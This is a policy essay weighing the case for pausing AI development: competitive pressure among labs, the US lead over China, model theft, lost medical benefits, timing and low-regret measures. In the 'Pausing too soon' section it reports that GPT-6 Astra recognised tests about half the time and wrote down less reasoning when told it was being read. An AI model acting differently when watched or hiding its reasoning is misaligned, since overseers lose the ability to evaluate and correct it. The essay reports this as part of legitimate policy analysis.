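If one AI company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. OpenAI's own rules reflect this problem, since they have allowed the company since 2025 to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

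A law that binds every American company would solve this within the United States but not abroad. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no more than six to twelve months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). By those estimates, Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than either gap, but a complete two-year American halt would last at least twice as long as the lead over Chinese models.

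That calculation assumes Chinese developers would keep moving at the same speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push much further once it caught up. Some Chinese progress may also depend on American work. Amodei wants to stop what he calls unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese developers rely heavily on this copying, slower American progress would slow them too. Nobody has measured by how much, so a government should not count on that slowdown when planning a long pause.

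Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in their conversation with Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. The two policies suit different forecasts. A longer lead makes an American slowdown more feasible in 2027, when a treaty is unlikely to be ready. Under a fourteen-year forecast, cooperation probably matters more, because China has time to develop its own chips.

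Neither government welcomed Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The two countries have since begun to talk about AI risks, but a slowdown in both remains a distant prospect.

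### Theft

The theft of a model could make a later pause nearly impossible. If a company trains a very powerful system, finds that it is dangerous and holds it back, another country might then steal it. The company would face a rival with the same technology and perhaps less caution, which would give it a strong incentive to proceed despite the danger. Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent such a theft.

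Christiano concludes that the pause should come before the dangerous system exists. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to stop later. thezvi thinks people worry far too much that rivals would overtake American companies during an ordinary pause, but agrees that theft could be a much bigger problem.

This seems right for an automated researcher, which a company could keep on a few isolated computers. It is harder to apply to a model sold to customers, because protecting a copy on every cloud provider's machines from a foreign intelligence service may be impossible. A company could meet Christiano's condition for its secret research and still have its products stolen. Nobody has publicly specified how much security would be enough to lift the pause. Without a clear standard, companies could declare success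 too early or governments could prolong the pause indefinitely.

### Lost benefits

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a two-year delay. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan also warn against taking a slowdown lightly, since advanced AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

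Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine even if companies built nothing more powerful. A pause would therefore sacrifice fewer benefits, but some cures may need better models. Christiano's proposal would delay those cures, while a rule limiting only AI research might still let companies build specialised tools for medicine.

A hypothetical example shows how the forecast affects this trade-off. Advanced AI would give people 50 years of benefits, and a two-year pause now would reduce that to 48. If arrival is near, not pausing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys all the benefits, and pausing cuts that chance to 10%. If arrival is distant, pausing now doesn't change the risk.

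| Chance that arrival is near | Expected years of benefit without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.0 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| 20% | 48.0 | 47.0 |

Pausing is better if the chance that transformative AI arrives soon is above roughly 40%. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 are on opposite sides of that figure, so with these numbers they could agree about the danger and still disagree about pausing.

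The example understates the case for a pause in one respect, because it counts only the future benefits a disaster would destroy and leaves out what people already have, including their lives. Including those losses would lower the threshold. But if a pause reduced the danger by only a tenth, instead of half, it would not be worth a two-year delay even if transformative AI were certain to arrive soon. The case for delay therefore depends at least as much on whether the extra time would make AI safer as on how soon AI would arrive.

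### Pausing too soon

In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and others called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from current models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies don't.

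A similar objection applies to a pause today, which Erdil thinks would be too early. Patel subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If voters saw no reason for a pause, it might collapse within months, and companies would then find it harder to win support for another.

It is hard to know when to pause, because tests of the models are becoming less reliable. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and when they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If better models hide their behaviour more successfully, waiting for clear evidence could delay a pause until it no longer helps.

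These arguments favour pausing at different times under different forecasts. A two-year pause in 2038 would move a 2040 arrival to 2042, just as a pause today would, but researchers would have much better models to study. Waiting that long is not an option if an automated researcher arrives in 2027.

### The costs of acting too early or too late

The environmental cases suggest that people notice the cost of precautions more readily than the harm from waiting. Prevention costs an identifiable company money soon, while the harm spreads over many people and many years. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, write that estimates of such harm have often been far too low. For example, they put the damage from lead at €1.50 per gram, mainly because children exposed to it lose intelligence and later earn less. Petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre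 until the 1970s, which implies damage of 4 to 6% of GDP a year in EU countries, not counting heart disease.

The result also depends heavily on how much weight people give to the future. An American study that discounted future earnings by 10% a year valued the damage at eight US cents per gram, whereas a European study without discounting valued it at €5.90. Someone who dismisses an AI risk because it is 24 years away may likewise be using a high discount rate. At 10% a year, harm in 2050 counts for about a tenth as much as the same harm today, while at 1.4%, the rate behind the €1.50 estimate, it counts for about 72%.

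Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at an American army base, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research did far less harm, and biologists could relax the rules afterwards.

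Few false alarms in environmental history have been studied well, so that history cannot show how often AI warnings will be wrong. It is more useful for judging the consequences of a mistake. A precaution that people can easily reverse needs less evidence than one that delays medical progress by years.

### Does the right course depend on the forecast?

A response that started from nothing today and moved at the usual pace would finish in 2039 at the earliest, one year before Erdil's date for full automation. Even forecasters who expect slow AI progress therefore have reason to support preparation now.

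Erdil accepts much of this. He and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a plan that makes sense in either case. Even Erdil's 20% is far higher than the chance of a house fire, and people insure against fires they don't expect. Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, uses fire insurance to explain that warning of a risk is different from predicting a disaster. He argues separately for a moratorium, and says that those who oppose one are relying on AI progress to stall or on alignment to turn out easy. The insurance comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty before acting, but how much precaution is justified still depends on its drawbacks, and a moratorium has far greater drawbacks than better data-centre security.

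Fist and Khan's advice centres on that distinction. They favour "low-regret" steps, which would do little damage if the risks proved overblown and would make a slowdown possible if they proved real. The next table applies this idea to the measures in this debate.

| Measure | When it is worth taking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and research secrets | Under any forecast | Theft is harmful at any date, and a later pause depends on preventing it |
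| Outside evaluators and tests of models used inside companies | Under any forecast | They give earlier warning and can stop if they prove useless |
| Ways to verify a slowdown, and a draft agreement | Under any forecast | They take years to prepare and restrict nobody until governments use them |
| A short wait before a new model helps build the next | Under any forecast | It costs little while research is slow |
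| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Once AI does much of the research | It limits fast self-improvement but is a real burden before then |
| Stopping algorithmic progress | Only if arrival is near | It delays useful products, and a later pause would teach researchers more |
| An industry-wide pause of a year or more | Only if arrival is near | It has the highest cost and may use up the lead over China |

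A permanent ban does not fit in the table because the case for it depends mainly on whether anyone could ever build superintelligence safely. Someone who thinks that is impossible would support the ban whether they expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2050.

"Near" should mean within about three years. That is long enough for a company to improve its security and for a government to use powers it already has, but much too short to negotiate a new treaty at the usual pace. Governments could agree in advance to start the more burdensome measures when AI does a certain share of a company's research, or when outside evaluators find that progress has reached a certain speed. Outsiders took more than a year to confirm the last acceleration, so governments would have to set that speed threshold well below the level they fear.
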